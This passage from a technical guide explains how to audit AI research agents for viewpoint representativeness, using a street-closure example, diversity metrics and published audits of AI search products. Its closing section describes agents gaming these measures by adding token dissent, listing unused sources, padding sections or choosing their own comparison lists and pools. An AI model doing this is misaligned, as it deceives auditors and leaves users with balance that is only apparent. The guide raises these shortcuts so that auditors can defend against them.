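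The best check is evidence that real people hold the view, such as a poll answer, a response to the council's consultation, or a reporter's interview with a named person. For the nurses, the agent could look for a hospital staff survey or a union statement about parking. Consultation responses aren't proof by themselves, because an organised campaign can submit hundreds of them. Minutes of a meeting where someone spoke are harder to manufacture.

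These checks work better for deciding how to present a viewpoint than for deciding whether to include it. If another search finds a second independent origin, or evidence that people hold the view, the report can include the viewpoint like any other. If it finds neither, the report can say that one anonymous post raised the point and that nothing else confirmed it. Someone who made up the view would then get one sentence with a warning, which is much less prominence than a fifth of the sources. A genuine courier with a single post would get the same sentence, which is a real loss, but readers would still see the point about delivery hours.

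### When no good source states the view

Sometimes the agent knows that a viewpoint exists but can't find anyone who explains it. Suppose the poll shows that 8% of affected people want disabled access, but the search has found no document expressing that view. The agent should first look for indirect sources, such as comments in the consultation report, minutes of the council's accessibility panel, or a charity's briefing on a similar street in another city. Such a briefing can explain why access matters, as long as the agent states where it comes from.

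If that fails, the report should still include the viewpoint and say what is missing: "In the poll, 8% of people wanted the street closed with access for disabled people. Searches of council papers, local news and disability charities' websites found no document in which any of them explain why." The reader learns how many people hold the view, where the agent looked, and whom to ask next. The agent shouldn't fill the gap with a document that only mentions disabled people in passing, because the list of sources would then hide what is missing.

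If the agent adds its own reasoning about why disabled access matters, it should label that reasoning as inference and keep it separate from the views it found. It should be equally careful with opponents' descriptions of a view. If the only page that mentions disabled residents is the traders' newsletter, which uses them as an argument against any closure, the report should attribute that account to the traders, because the people in the poll who hold D want the street closed.

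Sometimes the only source that states a view is a poor one, such as an abusive post or a page full of false claims. The agent can cite a poll to show that people hold the view, give their reason for it in neutral words, and check any factual claims separately. If the agent links to the poor source, it should present it as an example of someone making the argument, not as evidence that the argument is correct.

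When the only sign of a viewpoint is a model's suggestion that some group might object, the agent can report much less. For example, it can report that it searched for the views of dialysis patients who reach the clinic by minibus and found none.

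## Auditing an agent for representativeness

Any single report on the street could be balanced or lopsided by luck, so an auditor has to run the agent many times and score the results. Several measures are available for scoring, and they differ in which five documents they rate as most representative of the street.

### Coverage and distance from the poll

Coverage is the simplest measure, but it ignores how much room each viewpoint gets. To include that, the auditor can measure the distance between the selection and a reference distribution such as the poll. The version that is easiest to interpret is half the sum of the absolute differences,

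$$\text{distance}=\frac12\sum_v |q_v-p_v|$$

where $q_v$ is viewpoint $v$'s share of the selected documents and $p_v$ its share in the poll. The result is the share of the selection that would have to switch viewpoint to match the poll. The retriever's top five have 28 points too much A and too little of everything else, so their distance is 28 points.

Other measures come from information theory. Hada, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Digital "Echo Chambers"*, used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

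$$\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_v q_v\log_2\frac{q_v}{p_v}$$

It is zero when the two distributions match. The direction matters, though. In this direction, a viewpoint missing from the selection adds nothing of its own to the total, while in the other direction a single missing viewpoint makes the result infinite. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, $r$:

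$$\text{JSD}(q,p)=\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,r)+\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,r)$$

It runs from 0 to 1. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, none of these measures requires placing the viewpoints on a scale. The table gives scores for four selections for the street, counting one viewpoint per document.

| Selection | Viewpoints covered | Distance from the poll | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
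| 4 A, 1 B | 2 | 28 points | 0.126 |
| 3 A, 1 B, 1 C | 3 | 16 points | 0.054 |
| 2 A, 1 B, 1 C, 1 D | 4 | 20 points | 0.037 |
| 2 A, 2 B, 1 C | 3 | 20 points | 0.061 |

All three measures rank the retriever's top five last, so an auditor could call that selection unrepresentative without much argument. But the distance ranks 3 A, 1 B and 1 C best, while coverage and the Jensen–Shannon divergence rank the set with all four viewpoints best. The divergence does so because it penalises a share of zero more than an error of the same size in a large share. The last two sets tie at 20 points on distance, so an auditor who published only that measure would hide the fact that only one of them includes disabled access.

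The auditor also needs to know the best possible score. For five documents that carry one viewpoint each, it is 16, meaning 16 points from the poll. The score also depends on how the auditor counts documents with two viewpoints. A set with three A documents, one B and the D document scores 20 if the last one counts only for D, but 10 if the auditor splits its credit between delivery hours and disabled access.

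The reference mix used for comparison matters at least as much as the formula. Hada and colleagues compared Twitter conversations with all the tweets they had collected on the same subject. On immigration, more than 60% of conversations matched the overall mix closely, with scores below 0.05. But 78% of the tweets in that mix were irrelevant, and tweets critical of immigration outnumbered supportive ones by nearly two to one. When someone criticised immigration and a reply took a side, the reply was also critical 77% of the time. A conversation could match the mix even if the people in it met little disagreement. Similarly, an agent could match its own search results while presenting little disagreement. Hada and colleagues also divided every score by the largest one in their data, so scores from different audits that use this method aren't comparable.

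### Scoring the order of a list

Draws, Tintarev and Gadiraju (2020), in *Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics*, adapted measures from fair ranking to viewpoints. They all compare the top of a list with the whole list, over and over, as the top grows from one document to all $N$:

$$\text{bias}=\frac1Z\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{F(i)}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $F(i)$ measures how much the first $i$ documents differ from the full list, the logarithm gives early positions more weight, and $Z$ is the value for the most unfair order possible. To protect one viewpoint, the auditor can set $F(i)$ to the difference between that viewpoint's share of the first $i$ documents and its share of the full list. Draws and colleagues call this version nDD. They also tested versions based on a ratio (nDR) and on the Kullback–Leibler divergence (nDKL). To protect several viewpoints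 at once, they proposed nDJS, in which $F(i)$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

They tested the measures on made-up rankings of 700 documents with seven degrees of stance, from strongly opposed to strongly in favour. Opposing documents were 43%, 34% or 26% of the total. For each mix, they set 21 levels of bias, from always ranking opposing documents first to always ranking them last, and drew 1,000 rankings at each level.

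With no bias, nDD averaged about 0.08. It reached 1 when opponents were always first, but only 0.55 to 0.85 when they were always last, with lower scores for smaller groups. Bias against a small group is therefore the hardest to detect with nDD, and the street's D documents are only 5% of the pool. Draws and colleagues recommend nDD when the bias is mild or the protected group is small, and nDKL when the bias is severe and the groups are closer in size. They advise against nDR because its scores could exceed 1.

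nDJS scores are lower still. An unbiased ranking scored about 0.03. Going by the weights in the simulation, pushing one viewpoint to the bottom raised this only to between 0.07 and 0.09, while pulling one to the top raised it to about 0.2 (the paper's discussion reverses the two directions). So a score of 0.08, which looks negligible on a scale from 0 to 1, could mean that a viewpoint is ranked as low as possible. An auditor should shuffle the same documents at random a few hundred times and compare the real order's score with the shuffled ones.

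These measures also give odd results on short lists. If B has one of five documents, nDD is 1 when B is first, 0.38 when it is third and 0.48 when it is last. Putting the minority view first counts as the worst possible bias because the measure penalizes too much attention as heavily as too little. For five documents, the exposure shares from the section on attention are easier to interpret.

A more serious limitation is that a viewpoint absent from the whole list does not affect the score. If the agent never found D, then D's share is zero both in the top three and overall, which counts as a perfect match. The auditor can fix this by comparing each stage with the poll instead of with the full list.

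### How often deep research agents take one side

*DeepTRACE* audited nine AI search products and modes, with results as of August 27, 2025. Each system answered 303 questions, including 168 debate questions from ProCon. A language model split every answer into statements and, for the debate questions, labeled each statement as agreeing with the position in the question, disagreeing with it, or neutral. An answer counted as one-sided unless it had at least one statement on each side.

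| Deep research mode | One-sided answers | Statements per report | Sources listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 141.6 | 18.3 |
| You.com | 63.1% | 52.7 | 57.2 |
| Perplexity | 63.1% | 30.1 | 7.7 |
| Gemini | 80.1% | 23.9 | 33.2 |
| Copilot | 94.8% | 36.7 | 3.6 |

The number of sources and cautious wording are both poor guides to balance. You.com listed more than seven times as many sources as Perplexity but had the same rate of one-sided answers. Copilot had the highest rate of one-sided answers, but none of those answers counted as strongly confident.

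The rates are hard to interpret because all the debate questions were leading. One asked, "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" An agent that replied with a list of reasons was doing what the user asked, and it might do better with a neutral question. But the pass mark was very low. A report with 100 statements for a ban and one against would pass, as would a report on the street that gave A's case in full, mentioned lost trade once and left out C and D.

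Long reports also pass more easily. If every statement had an independent 1% chance of opposing the question's position, a report with 142 statements would include at least one opposing statement 76% of the time, and a report with 24 statements 21% of the time. Length could account for part of GPT-5's lead over Gemini. It doesn't explain Copilot's result, since Copilot's reports were longer than Perplexity's.

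Perhaps the most telling result is that GPT-5's deep research mode wrote a largely one-sided case for banning bottled water when asked why we should ban it, and an equivalent case against a ban when asked why we should not. An average stance score would hide this because the opposing slants would cancel out.

### Which sources AI systems cite

Other audits look at the sources instead of the text. *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (Minici, Consonni and colleagues, 2025) asked three models for the ten latest news articles on each of 24 topics, every evening for a week in May 2025, and compared the 504 answers with Google News.

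| System | Different web domains in the week | Average outlets per topic |
|---|---|---|
| Google News | 291 | 19.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 157 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 127 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 117 | 15.2 |

The difference per topic was statistically significant for Claude and GPT, but not for Gemini. Claude and GPT also returned more right-leaning outlets than Google News did, while Gemini returned slightly more left-leaning ones. GPT-4o mini returned 68 outlets with publicly known OpenAI partnerships more often, and ranked them higher, than the other systems did. That is a good reason to ask OpenAI about the pattern, but the comparison doesn't show that the partnerships caused it.

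A larger comparison seems to point the other way. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares six AI search engines with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries. The AI engines cited an average of 4.3 links per answer, against 10.3 on a traditional results page, but 37% of all the domains in the data appeared only in the AI results. The AI engines also spread their citations more evenly by the Gini index, which is 0 if every domain appears equally often and approaches 1 if a few domains account for nearly all appearances.

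The two audits measured different things. Minici and colleagues asked for news on one topic at a time, while Zhang and colleagues pooled citations across tens of thousands of queries, many of which were about entertainment or sport and only about 4% of which came from a collection of controversial questions. An engine can cite many domains across all its answers and still give each user very few; Grok cited no website in 82% of its answers.

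The Gini index can also mislead when used alone, because it counts only the sources that appear. If an agent cited five documents that all expressed viewpoint A, each from a different website, the index would be 0, which means perfect equality. Counting viewpoints instead of websites wouldn't help unless the auditor included the viewpoints with no cited documents.

In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) measured the same search and chatbot results against several reference distributions. Before the 2024 elections for the European Parliament and the US presidency, they collected about 4,360 pages of search results and 205 chatbot answers to neutral queries, such as "European parliament parties". They counted mentions of politicians and parties, then compared each political group's share of mentions with its share of the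 polls, the previous vote and press coverage.

In the European results, Google's mentions overrepresented the radical right by 32 percentage points compared with the previous election, 30 compared with the polls and 17 compared with the press. Using the press as the reference therefore removes nearly half of the apparent bias. ChatGPT overrepresented the radical right compared with the polls and the previous election, but not compared with the press.

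None of these references is neutral. If newspapers already give a party too much attention, a search engine that copies them will pass a test against the press but fail one against the polls. An auditor should publish both results because both are informative. The study also ignored tone when counting mentions, so an article warning about a party counted the same as one praising it. The chatbot results are much less certain than the search engine results because they are based on only 205 answers.

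### Audits from 2026

The models in those audits are now old. Several newer audits focused on the US midterm elections, but they mostly tested chatbots rather than full research agents. One was Hagar's experiment with six GPT-6 and Claude models, in which a remembered preference could change which sources the models cited.

The Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a Princeton field audit with 160 ChatGPT users in five states, in the last days before the vote. Participants used their own accounts and asked the same questions twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer's slant from −3 to +3. Asking twice is important because answers to the same question differ even when the memory setting is the same. If answers with memory on and off differ no more than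 two answers with memory on do, the audit has found no effect of memory.

The wording of a question can change the kind of source an agent cites as well as the source's slant. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a research group that studies online extremism and disinformation, found that models mostly cited government sources for generic questions and news media for adversarial ones. The mix of citations had no clear relation to accuracy, so auditing the sources can't replace auditing the answers, or vice versa.

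Some headline figures combine too many kinds of failure. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), researchers asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions and found that answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection 90% of the time. Nearly 36% had a factual error. A developer can't tell from the 90% figure whether to fix the search or the writing, and an agent could improve a great deal on one of the three criteria without changing the total.

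Products can also change during a study. In States United's *AI and Elections*, an audit of answers to voters' questions, Google's AI began returning lists of links instead of written summaries on or around February 2, 2026. An audit therefore measures a product at a particular time, and the auditor should repeat it.

### Questions, phrasings and repeated runs

An auditor of research agents could combine the better parts of these designs. Before seeing any reports, the auditor should define "representative" in writing and fix the reference distribution and the measure. Otherwise someone could choose whichever measure gives the result they prefer, as the street's four selections show.

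An audit should state where its questions come from and how they were chosen. ProCon covers national debates with two established sides, which are the easiest case for a search engine. A better sample would also include local disputes, questions with more than two viewpoints, and questions that people really ask. The last kind should be plentiful, since Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a February poll in which 39% of US voters said they were likely to use chatbots to learn about candidates or elections. The sample should also include some settled factual questions, so that an agent can't pass by treating everything as a matter of opinion.

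The auditor should word each question three ways, one neutral and one leaning toward each side, such as "Should the city close the street to cars?", "Why should the city close the street?" and "Why shouldn't it?" The scores for each wording should be reported separately. When the wording leans, the agent can reasonably give more space to the case the user asked for, but it should still tell the reader that other viewpoints exist. The auditor can also count the viewpoints that appear under all three wordings. If C and D appear only when the question is neutral, most people with an opinion about the street will never see them.

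The agent should answer each version several times. Minici and colleagues repeated ten requests with GPT-4o mini and found that pairs of runs typically shared about nine links out of ten. Full research reports may well vary more, because the agent's early results affect its later searches. A few repeats give only a rough estimate for a single question. If D appears in six reports out of ten, the true rate at which it appears could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%.

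For an average over many questions, it is better to add questions than repeats. If coverage varies between questions with standard deviation $\sigma_q$ and between runs of the same question with standard deviation $\sigma_r$, the standard error for $Q$ questions with $R$ runs each is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_q^2}{Q}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{QR}}$$

If both standard deviations are 20 points and the auditor can run 500 reports, running 50 questions ten times each gives a standard error of 3.0 points, while running 250 questions twice each gives 1.5. The auditor should also randomize the order of the runs, which is an option in the tool Hagar built. If all the neutral questions ran on Monday and all the leaning ones on Friday, an update to the model on Wednesday could look like an effect of the wording.

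### Logs of what the agent rejected

To find out why a report omits D, the auditor needs a log of every query, every result with its position, every page the agent opened and every passage that reached the writer. The log shows where D dropped out. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) took this approach in *Inside AI's election news diet*, tracing what five models searched for, found and cited on the 2026 Senate races.

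With a full log, an auditor can compare the pages an agent read with the pages it could have read. Suppose the pool has 15 documents in favour of the closure (+1) and five against (−1), for an average of +0.5. The agent opens one document, and 95% of the time it is a supporter. Over many runs, the documents it reads will average +0.9. If the log records the probability $P_j$ that the agent would choose each document, the auditor can undo this by giving the chosen document the weight

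$$\frac{1}{N P_j}$$

where $N$ is the number of documents in the pool. A supporter then counts as 0.79 and an opponent as 5. The average over many runs is 0.95 × 0.79 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.5, which is correct, but any single run gives either 0.79 or −5.

Xiao and colleagues make this usable for short searches. Their method predicts the stance of every document in the pool, uses the weights only to correct errors in those predictions, and applies only part of the correction. They tested it on the first two documents read in each of 216 runs of a public research agent. The average stance of those documents was off by 0.57 on a scale from −1 to +1, and the corrected estimate was off by 0.23. But the predictions alone were off by 0.24, so nearly all the improvement came from labelling the whole pool. An auditor who has the pool can probably get most of the benefit by labelling it, and a person could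 read all the documents in a pool of 20.

The method also requires every document to have some chance of selection. If the agent always opens the top five and never the other 15, the views in those 15 remain unknown, and the pool's average could lie anywhere in a range 1.5 units wide on a scale 2 units wide.

Estimating what the pool supports doesn't measure how much the agent's choices mattered, because a good correction gives the same answer for a fair agent and a biased one that searched the same pool. Xiao and colleagues measured the effect directly in an experiment with 4,800 runs, by replacing the agent's selection with random selection and running it again. Differences between corrected estimates had a rank correlation of only about 0.25 with the effects measured this way. An auditor therefore has to change the agent's selection rule and rerun the agent to find out whether the rule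 caused a skewed result.

### Checking the labels and the list

All these scores depend on correct document labels, and a 10% error rate can make D look nearly three times as common as it is. *DeepTRACE* compared its language model's judgements with those of human annotators and found a correlation of 0.72 on how confident an answer sounded and 0.62 on whether a source supported a statement. It gives no such figure for sorting statements into for and against, which determines whether an answer is counted as one-sided.

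Hada and colleagues checked their labels more thoroughly. Pairs of students labelled tweets independently and changed partners with each batch, while a fifth student sat in on the meetings where they settled disagreements. They began the full labelling only after three batches with high agreement and no changes to the guidelines. The pairs agreed on about 86% of tweets. Still, about three in ten of the tweets that the trained classifier flagged as supporting immigration, the less common view, did not support it. An auditor should check a random sample of labels and every document the detector assigns to a rare viewpoint.

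Using two judge models from different companies, as the Princeton audit did, protects against errors specific to one model but not against errors they share. For example, both could easily miss that a letter about loading times is an argument for C.

People with something at stake should check the viewpoint list. Before the runs, the auditor can show it to couriers, traders and disabled residents and ask what is missing and whether they would word their view that way. After the runs, the auditor can show them the report passages about their own view. Suppose Blue Badge holders point out that D combines two concerns, parking near the pharmacy and a place for taxis to stop. A report that mentions only parking would then cover four of five viewpoints instead of four of four. The auditor should publish the scores on both lists, since the lower score comes from the longer list and not from a change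 in the agent.

### What an outsider can do

An outside auditor can do most of this without the developer's permission. The main gap is in auditing what the agent does between receiving the question and citing sources.

| Part of the audit | Without the developer's help | What the developer could add |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, phrasings and repeats | Yes | A sample of what users ask, and a fixed model version |
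| Viewpoint list, labels and panel | Yes | Nothing essential |
| Report text and cited pages | Yes | Copies of pages as the agent saw them |
| Queries and opened pages | Only if the product displays them | A complete log |
| Rejected pages | Rarely | All results, with their positions |
| Chance of selecting each page | No | Logged probabilities, or reruns with random selection |

Zhang and colleagues studied only the citations that users see, and they propose auditing full retrieval traces next. They note that some products, including Grok, have begun to show parts of their search process. If a product shows none of it, an outsider can run the viewpoint queries on an ordinary search engine and use the results as a substitute pool. This can show that a page about disabled access was easy to find, but not whether the agent's own search returned the page and the agent left it out.

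The other option is to test the model in an open harness such as Hagar's, which logs every request and can return fixed search results. This gives the auditor nearly everything in the table, but the system tested is no longer the product people use. Even without a new harness, changing how the model is accessed can affect results. Damião and colleagues found that chatbots' rates of refusing election questions depended partly on whether the questions went through the developer interface. An outside auditor should therefore measure the public product first, then use an open harness to investigate the results.

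### Passing without representing anyone

Once developers train agents on a measure, a good score is no longer good evidence of representativeness, because every measure in this section has an easy shortcut. An agent can pass *DeepTRACE*'s test of one-sidedness just by adding "critics disagree, citing the cost" to every report. It can raise the coverage of its sources by listing a page about disabled access that it never uses. The unused page wouldn't look unusual, since 66.3% of the sources that You.com's deep research mode listed in 2025 were uncited.

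A second measure catches some of this. A 400-word report that devotes 370 words to A and ten to each of the other viewpoints has perfect coverage, but its word shares are 40.5 points from the poll, worse than the retriever's top five documents. The agent could then learn to pad the section on D until the word count is right, so the auditor also needs to test the content. The auditor could give the report to someone who knows nothing about the street and ask them why some people want access for disabled drivers. If the reader can't answer, the report hasn't represented D.

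An agent can also score well by choosing what it is compared with. If it supplies the list of viewpoints, it can list only two and cover both. If its report is compared with the pool of sources it retrieved, it can search narrowly and match that pool exactly. The auditor should therefore supply both the list and the reference. The auditor should also keep some questions secret and replace them regularly. Otherwise, an agent trained on ProCon's public questions could learn to write balanced reports on topics like bottled water but still omit the couriers' views from the report on the street.
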